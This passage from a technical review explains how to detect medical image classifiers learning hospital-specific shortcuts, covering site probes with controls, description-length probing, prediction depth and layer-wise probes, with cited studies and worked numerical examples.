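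Adnan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. I(X;Z) rose at first and then dropped sharply. Loss on test digits without patches began to rise after the drop started. The network fitted its training labels well with or without the patches, so the training score did not reveal whether it was relying on them. The researchers interpret the sequence as the network searching through good solutions until it finds the shortcut.

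The pattern was weaker in their other tests. When they put the patch on only some of the even digits, I(X;Z) fell much less. They also trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, choosing images so that the men had black hair and the women blonde hair. There, I(X;Z) levelled off at a lower value than in training without the shortcut. A developer with hospital data would struggle to recognise that as a warning, because there is usually no shortcut-free run to compare it with.

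Mutual information is very hard to estimate for large images and ordinary networks. Adnan and colleagues therefore used the NTK to analyse infinitely wide networks, and even then they could compute only an upper bound. They note that researchers dispute how far information-bottleneck theory applies to deep learning. A fall in I(X;Z) also does not by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut, because a network that kept only the signs of disease would compress its inputs too.

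### Can both be right?

The early and late results are compatible if a network starts using a shortcut before it discards the alternatives. In the MNIST experiment, the network could have used both the patch and the digit shapes at first, then discarded the shapes because the patch was enough. I(X;Z) would fall only when it discarded the shapes. Adnan and colleagues didn't measure how much the patch affected predictions before I(X;Z) fell, so their results can't rule this out.

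Rising confidence may also make site cues seem to be learned later than they were. A network could rely on these cues from epoch 2 and make the same mistakes at a new hospital from then on, while its log-loss there keeps rising because it becomes more confident in those mistakes. This could explain some of the late rise in log-loss on Camelyon17, but not the accompanying drop in accuracy.

Images from one hospital also contain many site cues, and the network may learn them at different times because some are harder to detect than others. A bright facility code is probably easier to detect than most diseases, while a faint compression pattern may be harder. The theories predict faster early learning only for cues that are easier to learn than the disease. Prediction depth, covered in a later section, also shows easy shortcuts most clearly in the first epochs.

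I find this explanation plausible, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures, in the same training run, how strongly the model encodes site cues, how much it relies on them, and how well it performs at a new hospital.

### What pretraining changes

Most medical image models start from weights trained on other images, so some cues may be easy to detect before medical training begins. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with one pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They fine-tuned both on chest X-rays and CT scans, adding an artefact to a chosen share of the diseased images. In the test set, they put the artefact on every healthy image instead.

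The two models did about equally well on ordinary test images. On the reversed CT test, their AUCs changed as follows as the artefact became a stronger cue in training:

| Artefact | ImageNet start | RadImageNet start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text tag | 0.84 → 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.22 |
| Denoising | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.60 |

At an AUC of 0.02, the model relied almost completely on the artefact. RadImageNet was not always safer. On X-rays, both models relied heavily on added noise, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. Both relied less on noise when every image had some and only the amount differed, which supports the idea that fainter cues influence models less. Juodelyte and colleagues measured reliance at the end of training, so their results don't show when it began.

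*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Broad shapes in an image have low frequencies, and fine textures such as scanner noise have high ones. To find which frequencies a network responds to, Lu and colleagues calculated how strongly its error depends on each pixel and split the resulting map by frequency. They call this breakdown the network's learning priority.

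The ImageNet model responded most to middle and high frequencies, where the noise and denoising artefacts also lie, while the RadImageNet model responded more to low frequencies. These differences largely persisted after fine-tuning on CT and knee MRI scans. Lu and colleagues then edited the pretraining images to test whether these frequency preferences affected reliance on the artefacts. Removing fine detail from ImageNet made its model about as resistant to the artefacts as the RadImageNet model, or more so. Boosting the high frequencies in RadImageNet made its model pick up the shortcut. The ImageNet edit also required merging its 1,000 classes into three, so frequency wasn't the only thing that changed.

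Switching to medical pretraining may lower performance. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) found that ImageNet pretraining outperformed RadImageNet in most cases across seven small medical datasets. But the reversed CT tests show that a model with a higher score can still rely more on shortcuts.

### What the learning rate changes

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learning rate affects whether a network stops relying on a shortcut it learned early. On coloured digits and small photographs, a network trained at a rate of 0.1 first relied on the shortcut and then switched to the true feature, while one trained at 0.001 kept relying on the shortcut.

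Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes the network confident sooner, which greatly increases the loss on conflicting images it gets wrong. Suppose 2.5% of images in a two-class task conflict with the shortcut, and the network always follows the shortcut. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%, the conflicting images contribute 36% of the total log-loss. At 99%, they contribute 92%, so training consists mostly of correcting them. With a low learning rate, the network can instead memorise the few conflicting images and keep using the shortcut.

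The effect held across several kinds of network, but Barsbey and colleagues did not test it on medical images. A learning rate that is too high makes training fail. The mechanism also needs some images whose site cues conflict with their labels, so it would not help with a dataset in which every positive comes from one hospital and every negative from another.

### When to save checkpoints

Saving only at the end of each epoch could miss the start of an easy shortcut, and stopping at the best validation score could miss a late decline. A sensible schedule is therefore dense at the beginning and sparser later, and runs past the point where the validation score levels off. For 10,000 training images in batches of 32, an epoch takes about 313 steps, and a 30-epoch run might use this schedule:

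| Part of the run | Save after | What it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Step 0 | Site signal that the pretrained weights already encode |
| First epoch | Steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 | Cues that the network learns almost at once |
| Epochs 1–10 | Every epoch | The true feature catching up, or failing to |
| Epochs 11–30 | Every fifth epoch | Late compression, memorisation and growing confidence |

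This makes 20 checkpoints, which take up about 560 megabytes for a network of seven million weights stored at four bytes each. Checkpoints saved just before and after any planned change in the learning rate are also useful, since the rate can alter how much the network relies on a shortcut.

No study has tested this schedule, and the right spacing will depend on the dataset. If the measurements jump between two checkpoints, the developer can restart from the earlier one and save more often. The rerun will reproduce the same stretch of training only if the checkpoint also includes the optimiser's internal state and the order of the batches.

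## How is a site probe run at each checkpoint, and what does its score mean?

To run a site probe, a developer freezes a saved checkpoint, computes its representations of validation images, and trains a small classifier to predict the hospital from those representations. Repeating this at every checkpoint shows whether the hospital becomes easier to predict during training. The score needs controls because it can rise when the network is only learning about disease, and it can be almost perfect before training begins.

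*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to monitor a network without affecting its training. One test used a 128-layer network with a connection that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers, which the training loss alone did not reveal. The probes predicted the labels the network was trained on, but the same method works for any label, including the hospital.

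### The procedure

The settings below mostly follow Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, which probed finished brain-MRI models for the site of each scan.

1. Choose probe images from the validation set, with the same number from each hospital and the same share of diseased patients. Use these images at every checkpoint.
2. Randomly assign 70% of the patients to train the probe and 30% to test it. Make 50 such splits and save them, so that every checkpoint faces the same ones.
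3. Load a checkpoint, freeze its weights, turn off random image changes such as rotation, and run each probe image through the network once. Save the representations at the chosen layers.
4. Rescale each number in the representation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the probe's training patients to calculate the rescaling.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression to predict the hospital, and score it on the test patients.
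6. Fit an identical probe for disease, using the same patients and splits.
7. Repeat step 5 with shuffled hospital labels.
8. Average each score over the splits and plot it against the training step, starting from step 0.

Logistic regression gives each hospital k a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k. For an image with representation h, the predicted probability of hospital k is:

p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) ÷ sum over all hospitals j of exp(w_j · h + b_j)

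Fitting finds the weights that minimise:

sum over training images of −ln p(true hospital | h) + (sum of squared weights) ÷ 2C

The second term is the regularisation, which limits memorisation by discouraging large weights. Rahbar set C to 1. A developer should keep C the same at every checkpoint, because changing it could change the score even if the image model stayed the same. Alain and Bengio point out that this kind of fit has no local minima worse than the best solution, so a lower score at one checkpoint is not caused by the probe's starting weights.

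The score is based on balanced accuracy, which is the share of images the probe gets right at each hospital, averaged over hospitals. Rahbar corrects it for chance, with K as the number of hospitals:

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

A score (d) of 0 means the probe identifies hospitals no better than guessing, and 1 means it identifies them perfectly. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 gives a d of 0.50 with two hospitals and 0.70 with six. Rahbar also replaces negative scores with 0, but it is better to skip this step for shuffled labels because it would push their average score above chance.

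### Layers, schedule and cost

The most important layer to probe is the last one before the disease output, because the model calculates its disease prediction from that layer. One layer from each main stage of the network is also worth probing, since site information can vary with depth. In Rahbar's first group of scans, the site score rose from about 0.70 at the first stage to 0.95 at the fifth. In a second group, from other sites, it levelled off or fell after the third stage. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that shortcuts appear differently across layers, depending on whether they are spread over the image or confined to one spot.

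Early layers can produce millions of numbers per image, because they compute each feature at many positions. The usual way to reduce the count is to average each feature over the image, but this can dilute a small cue, such as a facility code in one corner. Alain and Bengio's alternative is to keep the same random subset of the numbers every time.

The 20-checkpoint schedule from the previous section also suits probes. The case for saving often at the start rests partly on evidence from language models. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed a model for grammar and meaning across two million training steps. The earliest public checkpoint, at step 20,000, already contained close to the final amount of information for many tasks, so they retrained the start of the run and saved 29 more checkpoints. These showed that most of the learning happened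 between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Probing takes little compute compared with training. With 2,000 probe images and 20 checkpoints, the network processes 40,000 images. This would take under seven minutes at the speed Alain and Bengio reported for ResNet-50, about 100 images a second. They could read saved representations from disk at about 6,000 a second, so it is faster to save them once and fit all the probes afterwards. Rahbar's network produces 1,488 numbers per image across five stages, so at four bytes per number the whole run would need about 240 megabytes. Fitting site and disease probes at five layers with 50 splits takes 10,000 regressions over the 20 checkpoints, but these are small and don't need a graphics processor. A developer can use fewer splits for a first look.

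### Why the disease mix matters

Suppose hospitals A and B supply 1,000 images each, with 40% diseased at A and 5% at B, and a network's representation perfectly encodes whether each image shows disease but nothing else. A site probe does best by assigning every diseased image to A and every healthy one to B. It correctly classifies 400 images from A and 950 from B, or 67.5% of the total, even though the representation contains no information about scanner or protocol.

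The score can also rise gradually for this reason. If p_A and p_B are the disease rates, and the probe has only disease information to work with, its accuracy is:

½ + ½ × (p_A − p_B) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that a classifier using the representation detects, and specificity is the share of healthy images it labels as healthy. The table assumes the two are equal.

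| Sensitivity and specificity for disease | Site probe accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 50.0% |
| 70% | 57.0% |
| 80% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 67.5% |

Better disease detection alone can raise the site probe's score from 50% to 64% over 30 epochs, even if the network isn't learning to recognise the hospitals. Putting the disease probe's sensitivity and specificity into the formula, at the cut-off where their sum is highest, gives a rough estimate of how much of the site score disease could explain. The estimate will be too low if the disease looks different at the two hospitals, for example because A's patients are sicker.

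A safer probe set has equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients from each hospital, like the balanced validation set described earlier. But if a tenth of the data is for validation, that leaves only 20 images. Using only healthy images allows 60 from each hospital, or 120 in total. That is still small, because testing on 30% of them means testing on 36 images, where a probe with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from 67% to 93%. A developer who plans to use probes should therefore set aside more validation patients from the start.

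Other differences between patients can have the same effect as disease. Rahbar statistically removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the representations, and the site score in the deep layers kept at least 95% of its value. These three factors therefore explained little of the score, although unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, may have contributed.

A site probe may use disease information even when it could identify the hospital perfectly without it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a representation with separate numbers for the main task and an unwanted concept, here disease and hospital. They assume that the hospital numbers alone are enough for a perfect probe. Their proof covers probes that put the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest images, as logistic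 regression also tends to do after long training without regularisation. If the disease numbers help separate the few images closest to the line, giving them some weight widens the gap, so the probe uses them.

Balancing the probe set makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the proof depends on those few images, not on overall disease rates. The weights of even a perfect site probe are therefore an unreliable guide to which parts of a representation hold site signal. This matters most when someone uses the weights to delete that signal, because the deletion may also remove information about disease.

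### Patient splits, shuffled labels and repeats

The developer should split the probe's images by patient. Most patients attend only one hospital, so a probe that recognises a patient from another image also gets the hospital right. Without this split, its score would partly measure how well the representation identifies individuals.

If the developer shuffles the hospital labels, the probe's score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, something is wrong with the split or the scoring. It is better to shuffle by patient, so that all of a patient's images get the same random hospital. If patients appear on both sides of the split, the probe can then score above chance by recognising them, which reveals the mistake. Shuffling image by image hides it, because two images of the same patient can get different hospitals and recognising the patient no longer helps.

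Repeated splits matter because a single split can show an effect that isn't there. Rahbar compared pretrained models with an untrained copy on 30 combinations of model, layer and target (age, sex or autism diagnosis). Pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of the 30 on one split, but in only one when scores were averaged over 50 splits. The largest single-split lead, 0.241 against 0.084 for diagnosis, shrank to 0.023 after averaging. Site scores were steadier but still varied by about ±0.03 to 0.05.

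Splits show only how much the score depends on which patients train the probe. The developer must retrain the network with a different seed to find out whether a trend comes from the data or from one run's random starting weights. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used five seeds.

### Scanner identity in blood-cell images

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) shows how strong site signal can be in white blood cell data, even after carefully correcting for the mix of classes. The study used four public datasets, each from a different imaging system, including an automated cell analyser and a smartphone attached to a microscope. It took representations from 11 frozen pretrained networks, some specialised for blood cells or pathology and others trained on general images.

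Each dataset contributed 79 images of each of five cell types, so cell type did not predict the scanner. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear probes on 70% of the images, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with five random draws. They also trained scanner probes on one cell type at a time, which rules out any effect of the mix of types.

| Probe | Range over 11 networks | Mean accuracy | Chance |
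| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner, all cell types | 0.990–1.000 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Scanner, within one cell type | 0.974–0.999 | 0.990 | 0.25 |
| Cell type | 0.782–0.971 | 0.891 | 0.20 |
| Scanner, shuffled labels | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scanner was easier to predict than the cell type, even though the images are meant for identifying cell types. "Scanner" is shorthand here, since the datasets also came from different laboratories that prepared and stained the blood differently. The datasets don't consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva had to split by image. Cells from one patient may therefore have been on both sides of the split, and the researchers couldn't shuffle by patient to check. Any overlap could have raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain near-perfect accuracy in all 11 networks.

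The scanner score did not predict how much a network's performance would drop on a new dataset. Cell-type classifiers trained on one dataset did almost perfectly on new images from it, but their scores fell by 34–72% on the other three. The correlation between a network's scanner score and its average drop was only about −0.09. Every scanner score was between 0.990 and 1.000, so the scores barely varied and could hardly have predicted the drops.

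Sharma and Tapadiva also tried removing scanner information by deleting the three directions in each representation that best separated the datasets. After they retrained the cell-type classifier, its average score on the other datasets rose by 0.063 (on a scale from 0 to 1), with no loss on the original one. They take this as a sign that the classifiers had partly relied on the scanner. The gain was 0.145 for one general image model but at most 0.05 for DinoBloom, a family of blood-cell models, although all the models had near-perfect scanner scores.

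### When the score starts near 1.0

Shuffled labels can't show where site information came from. To investigate this, Rahbar compared three copies of one network, differing only in their weights, on brain scans of 546 people from six sites. At the deepest stage, the site score was 0.948 for the copy pretrained on brain MRI, 0.926 for the copy pretrained on CT, and 0.956 for the untrained copy with random weights.

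Rahbar also trained the probe without a network, directly on scans shrunk to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 values, which is too coarse to show much anatomy. On a subset of 331 people, the probe scored 0.95 for site and 0.33 for sex. The differences between sites were already clear in the images, and the networks had only preserved them.

In a case like this, the trend over training is not very informative, because a score that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, about as much as it varies from one split to another. The score will look flat whether or not the network relies on the site signal to predict disease. A clear fall would be more informative, because it would mean training was making the hospital harder to predict. Starting from pretrained weights doesn't avoid the problem. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) found that ImageNet features predicted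 the site almost perfectly before any training on X-rays.

A developer should run the probe on three baselines before looking at any trend in its scores: the checkpoint at step 0, a copy of the network with random weights, and the raw images shrunk to a small grid. If training starts from random weights, the first two are the same. For Rahbar's 3-D scans, the random-weight and raw-image controls took only a few hours on a graphics processor.

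Baselines don't carry over from one kind of data to another. Rahbar also tested functional MRI recordings of brain activity, and the site score was 0.81 for the raw data but only 0.36 after five random layers. A network trained on such data could start with a low site score that has plenty of room to rise.

### Measures with more room to move

Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top answer is right. Cross-entropy, the probe's log-loss on its test patients, also reflects how confident the probe is. Suppose the probe is perfectly accurate at two checkpoints, but gives the true hospital a probability of 90% at the first and 99% at the second. Its cross-entropy falls from 0.15 bits to 0.014 bits.

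Cross-entropy also gives a lower bound on how much information the representation holds about the hospital. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, write this as:

information ≥ H − cross-entropy

Here H is the uncertainty about the hospital before seeing the image, which is one bit for two equally common hospitals. The two checkpoints therefore encode at least 0.85 and 0.99 bits of information about the hospital. This measure also saturates, because it cannot exceed one bit here.

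Another option is to train the probe on very few patients, such as five, ten or twenty from each hospital. Ten may be enough for high accuracy if site signal is prominent in the representation, but the probe may need hundreds if it is faint. A site score that stays at 0.99 across checkpoints with full data might rise from 0.70 to 0.95 with ten patients per hospital. Small samples give noisy scores, so this takes many more random draws.

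Description-length probing combines the results from small and large samples into one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. Each label after the first block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gave to the true hospital. The total is the codelength, and a shorter one means the hospital was easier to learn from the representations.

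The table shows an invented example with 1,024 images from two hospitals.

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Bits per label, epoch 1 | Bits per label, epoch 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1,024** | **170 bits** | **81 bits** |

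An ordinary probe trained on 512 images would show no difference between these checkpoints, because its loss at both is 0.05 bits per label. The codelength halves because the probe at epoch 20 needs far fewer examples to reach that loss.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model, by probing for parts of speech. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the trained model's first layer (97.8%) than with a randomly initialised one (95.7%), but the codelength was about a third shorter (192 kilobits against 294). The accuracy ranking of two of the trained layers also changed with the probe's random seed, while the codelength ranking did not.

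Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a related version of codelength across training checkpoints, dividing each value by the codelength at step 0. For parts of speech, this ratio kept falling after the probe's ordinary score had levelled off. The same ratio would suit a site probe, and a value below 1 would mean that training had made the hospital easier to learn. As with any other site probe, the images need to be balanced, because if disease rates differed between hospitals, a network that was learning about disease would also shorten the code. The ratio may not help if the hospitals are extremely easy to tell apart. For example, if one archive stores its images with light and dark reversed, the probe could learn the difference from 16 examples at step 0, so the codelength would already be close to its minimum.

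### Could the probe be doing the work?

A general objection to probing is that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself. If a representation preserves every detail of an image, a large neural network trained on it could learn to recognise hospitals almost as if it had the original image. Its high score would then be due more to the probe than to the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

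| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units greatly reduced the memorising without hurting accuracy on the real task. Penalising large weights or training on fewer examples could also help, although using fewer examples lowered accuracy on a second, harder task. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training) and stopping early did not reliably help.

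Control tasks work because the same words appear in both the training and test data. A site probe tested only on new patients gains nothing by memorising patients, so a control task that gave each patient a random label would always score at chance. To measure memorising, a developer would have to deliberately put images from each patient in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient therefore removes much of the concern, but a large probe could still learn to combine faint traces of the scanner into a rule that works for new patients, even though the disease model had never made that information easy to use.

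Pimentel and colleagues reject the objection altogether. They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information a representation holds, learning the task is no different from finding the information. The best probe gives the tightest bound on that information, so the probe should be as powerful as possible. They also note that a representation can't hold more information about a label than the input it came from does. By that standard, training can't add site information beyond what is already in the image, and a rising probe score can only mean that the information has become easier to extract.

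The right probe therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. The last layer of most disease classifiers is itself linear, so a linear probe on the final representation measures site information in a form that layer could use. A separate test of reliance is needed to show whether the layer does use it. To check a claim that a representation contains no site information, a developer should use the strongest probe available, because a linear probe might miss some of that information. Both are easy to run. In Rahbar's main experiment, a small neural network scored within 0.02 of the linear probe at every layer, so the linear probe had missed little that the network could detect.

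## What can prediction depth and layer-by-layer probes show?

A site probe requires a record of which hospital each image came from. Prediction depth and layer-by-layer disease probes need only the diagnosis, so a developer can use them even if nobody recorded the scanner or thought to label the shortcut. Both methods show how early in the network's layers an answer appears. If a diagnosis that radiologists find hard is already clear after a few layers, the network may be using an easier cue. However, an obvious case of the disease can also produce an early answer.

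### Computing prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), introduced prediction depth to measure how hard an image is for a given network. After each layer, they found the training images with the most similar representations and took a majority vote of their labels. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, then used the measure to look for shortcuts during training. If v_l(x) is the vote for image x after layer l, the prediction depth of x is:

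PD(x) = the smallest l for which v_j(x) = v_l(x) at every later layer j

Baldock and colleagues count the raw image as layer 0, and they also require the vote to match the network's own final answer.

At each checkpoint, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run a fixed set of labelled training images, the reference set, through the frozen network and save their representations at each chosen layer. For large X-rays, Murali and colleagues shrank each layer's output to a grid of 8 × 8 positions.
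2. Do the same for a validation image.
3. At each layer, measure its distance to every reference image by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.
4. Take the 29 closest reference images and count how many have the disease.
5. Find the layer after which the majority no longer changes.

Suppose a network with four hidden layers classifies X-rays from two patients with pneumonia. Patient 1's X-ray shows a faint patch in the lung. Patient 2's X-ray has a facility code in the corner that appears mostly on images of sick patients.

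| Layer | Patient 1: votes for pneumonia | Patient 2: votes for pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (raw image) | 12 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| 1 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 | 13 | 26 |
| 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 4 | 25 | 28 |
| 5 (output) | 28 | 29 |

For Patient 1, the majority changes to pneumonia at layer 1, back to healthy at layer 2, and to pneumonia again at layer 3, where it stops changing, so the prediction depth is 3. For Patient 2, the prediction depth is 1.

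Early in training, the vote may be nearly even at every layer. Murali and colleagues treat a vote as invalid if it is within ten percentage points of half, which with 29 neighbours means 12 to 17 votes. If any of the last three layers has an invalid vote, the image's depth is undefined.

Whether the method detects a hospital shortcut can depend on the mix of diseased and healthy reference images. In the earlier two-hospital example, 40% of the patients at A and 5% at B have the disease. A layer that grouped images purely by hospital would give an image from A about 12 votes for disease and an image from B one or two. The majority vote would be "healthy" at both hospitals, so it would not distinguish them. If the developer instead uses all 450 diseased images and a random 450 healthy ones as the reference set, the same layer gives about 20 votes for disease at A and four or five at B, so the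 majority vote is "disease" at A and "healthy" at B.

### Why an early answer is suspicious

Murali and colleagues note that early layers tend to detect simple patterns, which later layers combine into more complex ones. Networks also tend to learn easy cues first, the simplicity bias described earlier. The researchers add that a shortcut harms performance elsewhere only if the network finds it easier than the real signs of disease. A harmful shortcut should therefore produce answers in early layers during early epochs. Radiologists find pneumonia and collapsed lungs hard to diagnose, so early answers for these conditions are suspicious.

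There is good evidence that networks learn images with greater prediction depth later in training. On four datasets of small photographs and digits, Baldock and colleagues found correlations of 0.70 to 0.83 between an image's prediction depth and the training step after which the network's answer for that image stopped changing.

To test whether only easy shortcuts do harm, Murali and colleagues stacked two small pictures, one above the other. Both pictures predicted the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the top one, the shortcut, and measured how well the network predicted the label from the bottom one alone. They judged the difficulty of each kind of picture by its mean prediction depth.

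| Shortcut (mean depth) | True feature (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

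Guessing would give 50%, so the network learned almost nothing about the true feature when the shortcut was much easier. In the last row, the shortcut and the true feature were close in difficulty, and results varied widely between runs. The cue the network learned seemed to depend on its random starting weights.

A hard shortcut could still be harmful in a hospital dataset. In the domino task, as in the theoretical models discussed earlier, the true feature predicts the label perfectly, whereas signs of disease on an X-ray do not. A network could still learn a faint scanner texture later in training, and this might never cause its predictions to settle in an early layer.

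### Disease and health from different sources

Murali and colleagues applied the method to two chest X-ray datasets in which the source strongly predicted the label. In one, 90% of the pneumonia images came from CheXpert (Stanford) and 90% of the healthy images from MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital). For the other, they followed DeGrave and colleagues' design, taking COVID-19 images from online repositories and negatives from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset.

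In both cases, the prediction depths had a very high peak within the first four layers. This peak was already visible at epoch 2. Grad-CAM heat maps, which show the image regions that most affect an output, highlighted areas outside the lungs at layer 4.

They tested the effect of balancing the training data on photographs, but they don't report prediction depths for X-ray models trained with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each source. In the photograph test, they trained a network to tell cows from birds using pictures in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Its depths peaked at layer 1, and its accuracy was only 59.9% on test pictures with the backgrounds swapped. After training on a balanced set, the depths moved to later layers and accuracy rose to 80.2%. This makes it more likely that the early peaks in the X-ray models came from the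 source.

### Chest drains, epoch by epoch

Only one experiment in this section tracked prediction depth during training on real medical images with a naturally occurring shortcut. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH X-rays to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. This problem is similar to learning hospital-specific signal, though a drain is not itself hospital-specific. The NIH images have no drain labels, so the researchers trained a separate network on MIMIC-CXR to find the drains.

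After epoch 1, the distribution of prediction depths peaked at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 barely changed in height for the rest of training. Many other images initially had an undefined depth and gradually joined the peak at layer 88. Heat maps showed that the initial layers were responding to drains and irrelevant artefacts, which the accuracy and AUC curves did not reveal.

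In the trained network, AUC was 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Murali and colleagues also compared two versions of the dataset, one in which every diseased patient had a drain and one in which none did. Mean prediction depth was 53.4 with drains and 75.3 without. The network's average log-loss was 0.117 with drains and 0.232 without, so drains made the label easier to predict. Some of these differences may come from the disease itself, because doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

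A developer should plot the whole distribution of depths at each checkpoint, including the number of undefined images, because the mean can be misleading. Suppose that after epoch 1, the vote for 300 of 1,000 images settles at layer 4, the vote for 200 settles at layer 88, and 500 images are undefined. The mean of the defined depths is 37.6. By epoch 10, the vote for the 500 previously undefined images also settles at layer 88, and the mean is 62.8. The vote for the same 300 images still settles at layer 4, so the higher mean doesn't show that the network has moved away from the easy cue.

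### Locating a shortcut by comparison

An early peak is easier to interpret when compared with results from a model that could not have learned the shortcut. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used this kind of comparison to find the layers where a shortcut appears. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024), they trained one classifier on unaltered images and another on a set in which every image of one class had an artificial mark, such as a small red square or a semi-transparent curved line. They then ran both classifiers on the same test images, with the mark equally common in the two classes, and used Welch's t-test (a comparison of two averages) to check whether the mean prediction depths differed.

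Mean depth can reveal that something has changed but not where, so Boland and colleagues combined prediction depth with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over classes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If P gives disease a probability of 90% and Q gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.23. Using the two measures together, the researchers could isolate the layers where the shortcut appeared, across several kinds of mark, network and dataset. They also found that a mark's visual complexity, the depth at which it appeared and how much the model relied on it were correlated.

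Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this method always needs a dataset without the shortcut, and that nobody had tested it on natural site differences. Every hospital image comes from some scanner, so a developer can't collect images with no site signal. The closest substitute is probably a training set in which each hospital has the same disease rate. Comparing a model trained on that set with one trained on the original data would show the effect of the link between hospital and disease, provided the training sets are the same size.

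The depth at which a mark appears also doesn't reliably indicate what kind of mark it is. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, added patches to everyday photographs and varied how the patches related to the classes. Patches affected deeper layers more when they appeared on every image of a class rather than only some, and when they appeared in one class rather than several. The same facility code might therefore appear at different depths in two datasets just because the hospitals' disease rates differ.

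### Confidence at each layer

A linear disease probe at each layer gives a finer measure than a depth, because it shows how sure the answer is as well as what it is. Boland and two colleagues took this approach in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). Their probes average each feature over the image and feed the averages into a single linear layer. If f(x) is the probability of disease that a probe gives to image x, the probe's confidence over a set of images is:

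C = sum over images of |f(x) − 0.5|

Dividing by the number of images gives an average between 0 and 0.5. A probe that gives three images probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 has an average confidence of 0.27.

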